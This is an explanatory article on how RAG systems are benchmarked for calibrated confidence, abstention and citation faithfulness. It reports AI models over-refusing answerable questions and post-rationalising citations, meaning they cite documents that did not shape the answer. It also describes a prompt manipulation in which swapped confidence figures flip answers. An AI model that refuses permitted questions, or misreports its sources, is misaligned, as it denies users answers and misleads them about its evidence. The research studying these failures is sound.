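Methods with higher accuracy tended to have smaller prediction sets, with a correlation of −0.76. Some of this correlation is arithmetic, because a system that guesses among five options needs sets averaging 4.5 options to reach 90% coverage, while one that is right 90% of the time needs only its top choice. Set size is most informative when comparing systems with similar accuracy, such as Naive RAG and REPLUG on ODEX.

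Averaging set sizes over different datasets is also risky, because the same size can reflect different levels of uncertainty when the number of answer options differs. Naive RAG's average set size was 2.65 on HealthVer, close to the maximum of three, and 2.46 on LCA, which has at least five options.

### Irrelevant documents and misleading confidence

To test the effect of retrieval noise, Nguyen and colleagues added ten random documents to the ten that each method retrieved. The results for Naive RAG were:

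| | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval | Accuracy with added noise | Set size with retrieval | Set size with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODEX | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 1.69 | 1.64 |
| LCA | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 2.46 | 4.47 |
| DialFact | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 2.05 | 2.36 |

On LCA and DialFact, the noise removed almost all of retrieval's benefit. The random documents may have confused the model or pushed the useful text out of the prompt. LCA's documents average about 259,000 characters, and at least one method, Fusion, cut the retrieved text to 4,000 tokens.

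These larger sets are compatible with the earlier finding that even a random passage can make a model look surer, because agreement among sampled answers can rise while accuracy falls. With conformal prediction, lower accuracy on the calibration questions raises the threshold, so the sets grow even if the model looks just as sure. Coverage stayed at 90% or more for Naive RAG in all three noisy tests, which suggests that the thresholds adjusted.

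In another test, the model answered once, was shown the percentage confidence it had given each option, and then answered again. With Naive RAG, this hardly changed accuracy but made the sets larger on six of the eight datasets. RAT did much worse, with accuracy on CRAG falling from 0.67 to 0.48.

Nguyen and colleagues then swapped the highest percentage with a lower one, so that the prompt showed the wrong option as the model's preferred one. They left the documents and options unchanged. Naive RAG's accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on LCA and from 0.40 to 0.29 on OlympiadBench. An attacker who could insert false confidence figures into a prompt might therefore change the answer without altering the documents.

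The same test shows why set size should be read with coverage. When the model had no retrieved documents, the misleading percentages reduced its average set size on LCA from 4.64 to 3.04, but coverage also fell from 91% to 60%, far below the target. Set size alone would suggest greater certainty. The thresholds evidently didn't suit these questions, perhaps because the calibration questions had no misleading percentages.

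### What multiple choice leaves out

URAG can show how different retrieval methods affect a model's choice among the same options if coverage is similar. For HealthVer, SciFact and DialFact, choosing among options is close to the original task, which was already to choose a verdict.

Most users of RAG systems get a written answer, though. A model that picks 1986 from a multiple-choice list might not have produced that year by itself. In a written answer, it might also have invented a minister, which it can't do when it only picks from a list. The list also always includes the correct answer, which a real document collection may not contain.

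URAG's method also needs the probability of each option, which many commercial models don't expose. Even when available, these probabilities may be misleading for models that reason at length before answering, because the reasoning may already have determined which letter the model will write. That letter's probability could then be close to 100% even when the answer is doubtful.

A tester without access to probabilities can sample repeated answers instead, as the agreement measures do, and this also works for free-text answers.

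### A guarantee that includes retrieval

Li, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *TRAQ*, used repeated sampling to build prediction sets for open questions. Their guarantee covers both retrieval and generation, and the method has four steps:

1. Build a set of passages that should contain the most relevant one, using a threshold on how closely each passage matches the question.
2. For each passage in the set, have the model answer the question 30 times, and group answers with the same meaning.
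3. Use each group's share of the 30 answers as its confidence, and keep the groups that pass a second threshold.
4. Combine the remaining answers from all the passages into one set.

If the passage set misses the relevant passage at most 5% of the time, and the answer set misses the right answer at most 5% of the time when the relevant passage is present, then the combined set misses the right answer at most 10% of the time. Li and colleagues also search for the split of this 10% that gives the smallest sets. At coverage targets of 80% and 90%, the search made the sets 16.2% smaller on average than without it.

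The table shows how many different meanings the sets contained on average when GPT-3.5 answered the questions:

| Coverage target | TriviaQA | BioASQ (biomedical) | Natural Questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| 80% | 3.7 | 4.4 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| 90% | 5.9 | 8.9 | 10.3 | 12.6 |

Raising coverage from 80% to 90% made the sets 59% to 103% larger, so even a modest difference in coverage can make two systems look very different. Large sets are also hard to use. When asked who played in *A Star Is Born* with Judy Garland, TRAQ returned the correct answer, James Mason, along with Lady Gaga, Sid Luft, Danny Kaye and Garland herself.

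TRAQ could compare two systems by the set size each needs for the same coverage, even if neither exposes its probabilities. But the published tests included only questions for which the retriever had found the relevant passage among its top 20 and the model had given a correct answer at least once in 30 tries. If only 70% of real questions meet both conditions for a system, 90% coverage of those questions could mean as little as 63% coverage overall. Filtering separately for each system would also hide the weaker system's failures, because it would remove that system's hardest questions from its test.

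Li and colleagues also used a lenient definition of a correct answer. They accepted any answer whose word-overlap score with the reference was above 0.3, which limits how meaningful the guarantee is. Researchers are still extending conformal methods to retrieved evidence, as in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026).

### When the system searches several times

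In an agentic system, an early mistake can affect every later search. Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi's R2C method estimates confidence by disturbing this process and checking whether the answer changes (*Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, 2026).

The system first answers normally. R2C then produces ten more answers, each time making one of three changes: it rewords a search query, tells the model that what it has found so far is unhelpful, or asks it to check its final answer against the evidence. After the change, the system continues as usual. If eight of the ten new answers match the original, the confidence is 80%.

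Soudani and colleagues tested R2C on five agentic systems, all running on Qwen2.5-7B, with 500 questions from each of three datasets. Its average AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.77 for the next-best methods. With three extra answers, R2C did about as well as two similar methods with ten. It also worked on GPT-4o mini, where the researchers couldn't calculate P(True) because they had no access to token probabilities.

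One R2C experiment directly tests whether confidence scores can be compared across systems. All five systems answered each question, and a selector added up the R2C scores for each distinct answer and chose the answer with the highest total. The selector was right 39.9% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the best single system. A perfect selector would have reached 47.4%.

Adding up scores favors answers that several systems share, so agreement explains part of the gain. But choosing the single answer with the highest R2C score still gave 36.2%. This suggests that a high score means something similar across systems, at least when they share an underlying model and retriever, as they did here.

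A score based on how many changes an answer survives isn't necessarily calibrated. An answer that survives eight of ten changes may not be 80% likely to be right, because a system can make the same mistake every time. AUROC is also limited for comparing systems, because each system has its own mix of right and wrong answers. On GPT-4o mini, a system called SelfAsk got only 2% of the questions in the MuSiQue dataset right, so R2C's AUROC of 0.84 there depends on about ten correct answers.

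R2C compares short answers, such as names. A single agreement score is harder to interpret for long answers, because two of them may agree on some claims and disagree on others.

### Confidence in each claim

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give each claim in a long answer its own score. Their method, FRANQ, estimates whether a claim is true, and it allows for true claims that the passages don't support:

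P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true | faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true | unfaithful)

FRANQ uses a separate model, AlignScore, to estimate whether the retrieved passages support a claim. For long answers, it estimates the chance that a faithful claim is true from the answering model's token probabilities with the passages in the prompt. For an unfaithful claim, it removes the passages and measures how likely the model is to write the same words from parametric knowledge. It then uses labelled claims to convert these scores into better estimates of the chance that a claim is true.

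Suppose an answer says that a minister opened the Bob Marley museum, and AlignScore gives a 10% chance that the passages support this claim. The claim has a 90% chance of being true if the passages support it and a 30% chance if they don't. FRANQ's estimate of the chance that the claim is true is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 36%.

Fadeeva and colleagues tested this on long answers that four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, gave to 76 questions. GPT-4o with web search labelled the claims in the answers. People then reviewed the claims it had marked false or unverifiable and found that only about 40% of those labels were right.

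The main measure was PR-AUC, which summarises how precisely a method picks out false claims as it flags more of them. The main version of FRANQ scored 0.140 on Llama 3B, compared with 0.117 for P(True), and 0.173 on Falcon 3B, compared with 0.162 for the best general method. On Llama 8B, it scored 0.081, below the 0.102 for a simple measure of token entropy. On all four models, finding most of the false claims would also mean flagging many true ones.

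FRANQ did better on short answers, where it had the highest average PR-AUC for all four models tested. It also came first when GPT-4o had inserted false facts into half the passages. For that test, however, Fadeeva and colleagues changed FRANQ to score faithful claims using parametric knowledge instead of the model's confidence with the passages. An engineer wouldn't normally know that the collection was corrupted and the setting needed changing.

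These experiments compared confidence measures while holding the retriever and the answering model fixed. They show which measure is better at finding false claims in a given system's answers, but they don't rank RAG systems. PR-AUC also depends on how common false claims are, so a system that makes more mistakes can get a higher score. FRANQ needs token probabilities, so it has the same access problem as URAG.

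### Questions about pictures

Some RAG systems answer questions about images, such as where the bird in a photo usually lives. The system may misidentify the bird, retrieve the wrong article, or misread the right one. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Binz, Soudani and Hasibi (2026) try to account for all three risks with a method called LeMUQ.

LeMUQ measures how likely the model is to write the system's answer, such as "Canary Islands", with the photo and the article, without the photo, without the article, and without either. A small trained model uses the four sets of token probabilities to predict whether the answer is right. Its average AUROC on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B was 0.88, compared with 0.84 for an older trained method that uses only the probabilities from the full prompt.

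The LeMUQ scorer usually kept its advantage when Binz and colleagues changed the retriever, as long as the prompt still included a document. It transferred less well between answering models. A scorer trained and tested on LLaVA had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.87, but one trained on Qwen3 and tested on LLaVA had only 0.67 to 0.72. The older method did better in all six of these tests, so a benchmark that used LeMUQ to compare models might need a separately trained scorer for each one.

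## When should a system decline to answer, and how should that be scored?

A system can use its confidence to decide when to abstain (decline to answer because the evidence or the model's knowledge is insufficient). Benchmark designers have to decide when abstaining is correct before they can score it, and researchers disagree about when it is.

### When "I don't know" is the right answer

The museum question can be hard to answer when the retrieved context gives no year, a wrong year or two different years. It can also be hard when the context lacks the year but the model already knows it from training.

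In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient if it contains the information needed for a plausible answer. Checking this doesn't require a reference answer, so software can do it while a system is running. But the plausible answer doesn't have to be true, so a page that gives only the wrong year is sufficient. A page that gives two years is insufficient if nothing shows which is right.

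Trust-Score, the metric in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024), uses a different rule. A question is answerable only if the passages support at least part of the reference answer. Otherwise the model must decline, even if it could answer correctly from its training. *ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method that also lets the model use parametric knowledge, so it should decline only when neither the passages nor its training supplies the answer.

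| Retrieved context | Sufficient? | Trust-Score | ERA, if the model knows 1986 | ERA, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The *Gleaner* report | Yes | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Undated photos | No | Decline | Answer | Decline |
| A page giving both 1986 and 1987 | No | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| A page giving only 1987 | Yes | Decline | Answer | Decline |

If the context contains only undated photos and the model knows the year, the right behaviour depends on the product. A hospital that wants answers only from its own guidelines needs Trust-Score's rule, but ERA's would serve a tourist better. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the model is expected to use parametric knowledge in many applications. Benchmark designers therefore have to tell the model which rule applies. When a page gives both years, the most helpful reply may be to report both, which is neither a plain answer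 nor a refusal.

### How sure should a system be before it answers?

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses k points. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is:

p − k(1 − p)

Answering pays only when this is above 0, which means:

p > k / (1 + k)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, any guess with a chance of being right is worth making. With a penalty of 1, a system should answer only if its confidence is above 50%. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9.

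The penalty for wrong answers can change which system looks better. In Do Rosario and colleagues' test, when the collected page lacked the answer, Google's product gave 33 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, while CustomGPT.ai's gave 6 correct and 3 wrong.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed | Google's product | CustomGPT.ai's product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0% | 33 | 6 |
| 1 | Above 50% | 13 | 3 |
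| 3 | Above 75% | −27 | −3 |
| 9 | Above 90% | −147 | −21 |

The ranking of the two products reverses when the penalty for each wrong answer is about 1.6 points. Google's product gave 27 more correct answers than the other and 17 more wrong ones, so about 61% of its additional answers were right. Those answers improve its score only if the required confidence is below about 61%. At a penalty of 3, both products would score below 0, the score of a product that never answered.

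In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose the same scoring rule, but start from the confidence threshold t and set the penalty at t/(1 − t). (They give a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.) Nine of the ten popular language-model benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that such scoring rewards guessing even when a system uses retrieval, because a guess can still earn a point when a search finds nothing useful.

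Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in each question's instructions. Ideally, the penalty for a mistake would reflect the harm it does, but that harm varies between users and applications. They therefore accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds, as long as the model is told what they are. Without a stated threshold, cautious and bold models are in effect tested under different rules.

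A threshold wouldn't help System A, the calibrated system from the earlier example, because it was 60% confident in every answer. It would answer everything at a penalty of 1 and nothing at a penalty of 3.

Some benchmarks set the trade-off through weights instead. Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024), in *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, add 0.7 times the share of answerable questions a system gets right to 0.3 times the share of unanswerable requests it handles acceptably. On a test built from MuSiQue, whose questions need several reasoning steps, GPT-4o scored 37.4% and 59.8% on the two parts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 30.2% and 87.8%. Claude's combined score is higher, at 47.5 against 44.1, but GPT-4o's would be higher if correct answers had a weight above about 0.8. Peng and colleagues say that no single weighting suits every system and that users should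 choose their own.

### How Trust-Score separates the model from the retriever

If the retriever misses the right passage, an ordinary accuracy score falls even when the model reads its passages perfectly. Song and colleagues avoid this by judging the model only on what its passages contain. Trust-Score is the average of three scores:

Trust-Score = (F1_GR + F1_AC + F1_GC) / 3

F1_GR, for "grounded refusals", measures whether a model answers and declines in the right cases. It averages two F1 scores, one for declining when the passages lack the answer and one for answering when they contain it. A model therefore can't do well by always making the same choice, but its score also depends on the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. ASQA, one of the test sets, has 610 answerable questions and 338 unanswerable ones, so a model that always answers gets 39% and one that always declines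 gets 26%. On QAMPARI, which has 295 answerable questions and 705 unanswerable ones, always answering gets 23% and always declining gets 41%.

Trust-Score measures answer correctness with F1_AC, which counts only the claims that the retrieved passages support. Suppose a full answer contains four claims, but the passages support only two. Under an older measure, a model that stuck to the passages could score at most 50%, while one that added the other two claims from parametric knowledge could score 100%. Under F1_AC, both models can score 100%, and the added claims don't raise the score.

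The metric averages these results twice, once over the questions the model answered and once over the questions the passages could answer, then combines the two averages into an F1 score. Answering an unanswerable question lowers the first average, and declining an answerable one lowers the second.

F1_GC covers citations. An entailment classifier checks whether the cited passages support each statement and whether the individual citations are relevant.

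Scoring does not fully separate a model's use of the passages from its parametric knowledge. If a passage contains a fact the model already knew, the model gets credit for stating it even if it ignored the passage. Song and colleagues tried to measure reliance on parametric knowledge by counting correct answers to questions that the passages couldn't answer. GPT-4 gave more of these answers than the open models did. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this count misses facts that the model knew and the passages also contained.

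They also trained models to score better, using 19,000 pairs of good and bad responses. The results are now mostly of historical interest. Llama-3-8B scored higher with this training than with an earlier method called FRONT: 69% against 57% on ASQA, 55% against 19% on QAMPARI, and 45% against 27% on ELI5, a set of questions that need longer answers. The FRONT version answered at least 99% of the questions in each set, which means much of the improvement came from learning to decline. The new version's answer-correctness score on ASQA fell from 62% to 54%.

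On ExpertQA, which wasn't in the training data, the trained Llama model scored 54.9%, about the same as GPT-4 at 54.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 24.8%, partly because its citation score was 10.7%. The Llama model was trained for this metric, while GPT-4 and Claude were only given a prompt with examples.

### Do unhelpful documents make models decline?

Joren and colleagues found that adding documents made models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from declining 84% of questions to 52%, GPT-4o from 34% to 31%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 100% to 19%. Some of this drop is desirable, because the documents often contained the answer. To determine whether each question's documents were sufficient to answer it, the researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test cases.

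When the context was insufficient, models often gave wrong answers instead of declining. But they were right 35% to 62% of the time. They guessed correctly on some yes-or-no questions, and on other questions they combined part of the answer from a passage with information learned in training. A system that declined whenever its context was insufficient would lose these correct answers.

Joren and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier to predict errors from both the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence. The user can choose how many questions the system answers. At some settings, using both signals raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2 to 10%, compared with using confidence alone. It made no difference for Gemma 27B on MuSiQue.

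Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, found that documents had the opposite effect. Qwen-2.5-7B declined 3% of questions without documents and 36% with ten unhelpful passages. The difference may arise because Gemini and Claude declined most questions without documents, which left them plenty of room to decline less, whereas Qwen declined very few.

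Qwen refused to answer some questions that it had answered correctly without documents. Zhou and colleagues call this over-refusal and count it as a fault, but Trust-Score would count these refusals as correct.

Unhelpful passages also affected calibration. Zhou and colleagues tested a Llama model of roughly 7 billion parameters on English questions. They excluded refusals and used agreement among 16 sampled answers as the model's confidence. They measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and correctness, where lower is better. The score was 0.127 without passages, 0.192 with ten unhelpful ones, and 0.026 with one helpful passage among nine unhelpful ones.

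They then trained Qwen in several ways. R-tuning teaches a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it gets wrong. Two other versions were trained with passages in the prompts. One version's training prompts contained only unhelpful passages, and it learned to decline when it didn't know the answer. The other's contained helpful and unhelpful passages together, and it learned always to answer. In the table, "overall accuracy" counts both correct answers and appropriate refusals.

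| Qwen-2.5-7B | Over-refusal, ten unhelpful passages | Overall accuracy, ten unhelpful passages | Brier score, ten unhelpful passages | Overall accuracy, one helpful and nine unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 36% | 29% | 0.325 | 86% |
| R-tuning | 68% | 46% | 0.408 | 83% |
| Trained with unhelpful passages | 27% | 62% | 0.216 | 79% |
| Trained with both, always answering | 0% | 43% | 0.189 | 82% |

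The best-calibrated version never declined, and the version that handled unhelpful passages best did worst when a helpful passage was present. The top-ranked version would therefore change if a benchmark measured only calibration or used only one kind of context.

### Separating ignorance from ambiguity

A model's uncertainty may come from a lack of evidence or from strong evidence for more than one answer. A single confidence score can't distinguish these cases. To separate them, ERA trains small additional networks to sort each question into one of four groups, according to whether the model can answer it correctly without the passages and whether the passages contain the answer.

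The networks give each group an evidence score eₖ of 0 or more. Uncertainty due to a lack of evidence is then:

u = K / Σₖ(eₖ + 1)

Here K, the number of groups, is four. If there is no evidence for any group, u is 1. If every group has a score of 8, u is 4/36, or 0.11. The estimated probability of each group is 25% in both cases, but u distinguishes the ignorance in the first case from the ambiguity in the second.

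One network sees only the question, and another also sees the passages. ERA calculates how far they disagree:

κ = m₁(S) × m₂(U) + m₁(U) × m₂(S)

The m₁ values come from the question alone, and the m₂ values also use the passages. S is the belief that the question belongs to a group whose passages contain the answer, and U is the belief that it doesn't. If m₁ is 0.8 for S and 0.1 for U, and m₂ is 0.1 for S and 0.7 for U, κ is 0.57. Training gives more weight to cases with a high κ, like this one, unless the network that receives the passages is very uncertain.

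Shin and colleagues describe κ as a measure of conflict between the model's knowledge and the text it retrieves, but both networks predict whether the passages contain the answer. If the model has learned 1986 and a passage gives 1987, the formula doesn't compare the two dates, so a high κ isn't direct evidence of a factual contradiction.

The method still improved results on three standard question sets. Shin and colleagues combined an F1 score for answering with one for declining. ERA scored 0.545 on Qwen3-8B and 0.604 on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.465 and 0.524 for DTA, an earlier method that trains on the same four groups. When neither source had the answer, Qwen declined only 41% of the time. Llama declined 76% of the time, but about half of all Llama's refusals were unnecessary.

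### Building questions that have no answer

SQuAD 2.0 (2018) paired passages with unanswerable questions that people wrote for them. *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) cites an analysis that found these questions generally easy to spot, because many had false premises or were off topic.

Other questions are unanswerable only because the document paired with them lacks the answer. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) examined 800 supposedly unanswerable questions in six languages. One asked when the second season of *This Is Us* came out on DVD. The answer was September 11, 2018, but the paired document didn't contain it.

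Peng and colleagues generate unanswerable requests for any collection of documents. Some ask about recent news that the collection doesn't cover. Others are underspecified, rest on a false assumption, make no sense, ask for something like a photo that the system can't provide, or would be unsafe to fulfil. On TriviaQA's documents, GPT-4o responded acceptably to 81% of the questions about missing news but only 17% of the underspecified ones. One underspecified question is "Is a pet allowed?", which gives no location. For these questions, asking for clarification also counts as acceptable.

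On MuSiQue, rewording GPT-4's prompt raised its share of acceptable responses from 62% to 86% but lowered correct answers from 49% to 44%. A third prompt raised acceptable responses to 88%, but correct answers fell to 16%.

If a benchmark lets models use parametric knowledge, it needs questions that neither the documents nor the model's training can answer. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) bases such questions on additions to the video game Minecraft. Its system retrieves from the game's wiki as it stood on March 31, 2025. The test has 700 questions about that version of the wiki and 300 about pages created later. One of the 300 asks how much protection copper horse armor gives. Qwen3 32B replied that the item isn't in the game, so it gives none. Thakur and colleagues count this as a failure, because not finding something in old documents doesn't show that it doesn't exist.

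They tested 27 models, some with reasoning both on and off, making 40 combinations. One round of retrieval increased correct refusals in 38 of them. This doesn't contradict Joren and colleagues, whose questions all had answers. But letting the model search up to two more times reduced correct refusals in 30 of the 40, while average accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Larger and newer models weren't reliably better at admitting they didn't know. Newer models may have seen the later wiki pages in training, so the researchers also checked how well models answered without retrieval. They can rebuild the test with a later cutoff.

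False passages are a harder case than missing answers. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same questions with different contexts. Each misleading context had one passage in which the right answer was replaced with a wrong one, such as changing a singer's name from Tami Lynn to Anne Archer, and four passages without the answer. When prompted to abstain if the context was insufficient, the models answered at most 3% of questions when the answer was missing, but 41.6% when the context was misleading. In 63% of those answers, they repeated the false information.

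Setiawan counts every answer to a misleading context as a failure, even a correct one. This standard is questionable because the prompt also told the models to use only the context. A model that answered "Anne Archer" was following that instruction, and its answer would pass a faithfulness test. Declining when the passage contradicted the model's own confident answer cut the failure rate to 13.3%, but it also discarded many correct answers to other questions.

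Benchmarks also need answerable questions to catch models that decline too often. On *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking wrongly declined 12% of the time, and smaller models such as Llama-3.1-8B tended to do so more often.

Sometimes a system should answer only part of a question. Suppose a user asks when the Bob Marley museum opened and who cut the ribbon, and the context gives the year but mentions no ribbon-cutting. The system should answer "1986" and decline the rest. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) points out that earlier tests, including those by Joren and colleagues and by Setiawan, score one answer per question, so they can't give separate credit for the two parts.

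## Can a benchmark tell whether an answer has been explained?

Suppose a system answers "1986" and links the year to the *Gleaner* report. Most readers would take the link as an explanation, but it could explain the answer in three senses. The report may support the date, which is citation support. It may have led the model to write the date, and identifying passages that did so is causal attribution. Or the link may just help the reader decide whether to believe the answer.

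A cited page can support an answer without having caused it. For example, a model asked when a museum opened may have learned the date in training and then linked to a page that happens to confirm it. A source can also cause an answer it doesn't support, as when the model reads that the museum celebrated its first anniversary in 1987 and answers "1987". *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) points out that a search for support may find nothing in such a case, whereas a search for causes would find the sentence the model misread.

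### Citation recall and precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that scores citation support automatically. A system answers 1,000 questions from each of ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5 and cites up to three passages for each statement (usually a sentence). An entailment classifier then checks the citations. ALCE uses only the passages that the statement cites, whereas claim-level faithfulness scores compare a claim with the whole retrieved context.

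Let C be the set of passages that statement s cites. Let φ(X, s) be 1 if the classifier finds that the passages in X, read together, imply s, and 0 if it doesn't. A statement's citation recall is:

recall(s) = φ(C, s), or 0 if s has no citation

Citation precision applies to each citation c. It is 1 if the statement has a recall of 1 and c isn't irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if it can't support the statement alone and the other citations can do so without it:

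φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

Here is how this works for an answer with three statements and five citations:

| Statement | Cited passages | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum opened on 11 May 1986. | *Gleaner* report; undated travel blog | 1 | Report 1, blog 0 |
| It opened five years after Marley's death. | *Gleaner* report; biography that dates his death to 1981 | 1 | Report 1, biography 1 |
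| A minister cut the ribbon. | *Gleaner* report | 0 | Report 0 |

Citation recall is 2 out of 3, or 67%, and citation precision is 3 out of 5, or 60%. The blog doesn't count towards precision because it can't support the date alone and the report supports the date without it. The biography can't support its statement alone either, but it counts because the report isn't enough without it. The blog would have counted if it had given the full date. Gao and colleagues chose not to penalise a second good source because readers may want one, especially for medical advice.

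The precision rule has the known flaw that it sometimes gives no credit to a citation that partly supports a statement. If the blog said only that the museum opened in 1986, a person would probably say that it partly supports the first statement. ALCE would still give the blog citation 0, because the blog lacks the day and month, which the report has. Gao and colleagues compared the classifier with human raters, who could give credit for partial support. Its labels matched theirs 85.1% of the time for recall but only 77.6% of the time for precision.

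Changing the metric can change how systems rank. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scores seven older models with ALCE's metric and a revised one. When the models received examples in the prompt and then refined their citations, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest precision under ALCE's metric (39.5%) but the fourth highest under the revised one (72.3%). Llama 2 7B fell from first to sixth.

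A system's citation score can also rise more than its citations improve. Gao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall. On the ASQA answers that people checked, this raised ALCE's recall score from 75.3% to 83.9%, but the human score rose only from 74.7% to 79.3%. Simply copying out the top passage and citing it gets almost perfect citation scores. ALCE therefore also measures whether answers are correct and fluent.

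Benchmark designers also have to decide which text to check citations against. Some RAG systems save space by having a model summarise the retrieved passages first. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a case in which citation precision was 0.86 when checked against the summaries and 0.12 against the original sources. An automatic procedure matched the summaries to their sources, so some of the gap may come from failed matches. The benchmark should still check the source, because a reader who clicks on a link sees the source and not the summary.

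### When the model cites a source it didn't use

Gao and colleagues also tested citations added after the answer was written. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered using only what it had learned in training, and a retriever then cited the best-matching passage out of 100 for each statement.

| | Correctness | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| ASQA, five passages in the prompt | 40.4% | 73.6% |
| ASQA, citations added afterwards | 38.3% | 26.7% |
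| ELI5, five passages in the prompt | 12.0% | 51.1% |
| ELI5, citations added afterwards | 18.6% | 15.5% |

Answers written without retrieved passages were almost as correct on ASQA as those written with them, and more correct on ELI5. The citations added afterwards scored badly because the model often wrote things that were true but didn't resemble any retrieved passage. ALCE doesn't prohibit this method, which could get a high score with a better search for matching passages, even though none of the cited passages had influenced the answer.

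A model can do something similar by itself when it answers from parametric knowledge and then looks for a document that agrees. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. If someone asks for the capital of Germany, a model that already knows the answer can write "Berlin" and cite a page that confirms it, which is the same text it would produce if it had read the page first. They call a citation "faithful" only if the document supports the statement and had a causal effect on it, so their term requires more than faithfulness does here.

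They looked for post-rationalisation in Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that Cohere trained for RAG:

1. The model answered questions from Natural Questions, using five Wikipedia passages and adding citations.
2. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited a source for, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different document.
3. The model answered the question again with the altered document in its context.
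4. The researchers checked whether it now cited the altered document for that phrase.

A bare phrase at the end of a document isn't evidence for anything, so a careful model shouldn't cite it.

| Document that received the phrase | Share of cases in which the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had rated relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

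Wallat and colleagues found that the model cited up to 57% of the documents they had altered by adding a phrase. They conclude that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalised, but the experiment doesn't quite show that, because nobody knows how many ordinary citations arise in the same way. Some altered documents may also look like reasonable sources, such as a page about penguins that ends with "Emperor penguin". And the model might have cited some of them on a second run even without the added phrase. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) repeats the test with a control that the original lacked. It also notes that the papers on three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, report answer quality but not whether the agents used the sources they cited.

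*Cited but Unused* (2026) tests this more directly by changing the evidence instead of adding a decoy. In the museum example, the tester would replace 1986 with, say, 1991 throughout the passages and their titles, then ask the question again. The model used the context if it answers 1991, and relied on parametric knowledge if it still answers 1986. The tester discards cases where the model gives both dates or neither, and leaves out questions that already contain the value.

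This test needs only one more answer per question and works on any model, but it has two weaknesses. It can't show which passage the model used, because the false date appears in every passage. It also measures what the model does when the context contradicts its parametric knowledge, which may differ from what it did when the two agreed. For example, a model might rely on the *Gleaner* report when it answers 1986 but reject the altered version because 1991 conflicts with its parametric knowledge. The test would then wrongly attribute the original answer to parametric knowledge.

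### Finding the cause by removing passages

Another way to look for a cause is to remove a passage and see whether the model becomes less likely to give the same answer. The simplest version, leave-one-out, removes one passage at a time. If v(S) measures how likely the model is to produce its original answer when it has only the passages in S, and D is the full set of passages, passage j gets this score:

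LOO(j) = v(D) − v(D without j)

Suppose the *Gleaner* report and the museum's website both give the date. The model has a 90% chance of answering 1986 with either passage or both, and a 10% chance with neither. Removing only one passage leaves the probability at 90%, so each gets a score of 0, as if the model had ignored it. But removing both would cut the probability to 10%.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by also looking at smaller sets of passages. They average the difference that a passage makes over every order in which someone could add the passages:

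φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (|D| − |S| − 1)! / |D|! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S that doesn't contain passage j. In the museum example, the report adds 80 percentage points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 40 points, the same as the website's.

An equal split can hide important differences, however. Here are three cases with the same Shapley values:

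| | Neither passage | Report only | Website only | Both | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley value, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either passage is enough | 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 | 40 |
| Each passage adds something | 10% | 50% | 50% | 90% | 40 | 40 |
| The model needs both | 10% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 80 | 40 |

An engineer would want to know which case applies, because deleting the report from the collection would do no harm in the first case but would ruin the answer in the third. Reporting both scores would help, although two numbers per passage can't describe every interaction among ten passages.

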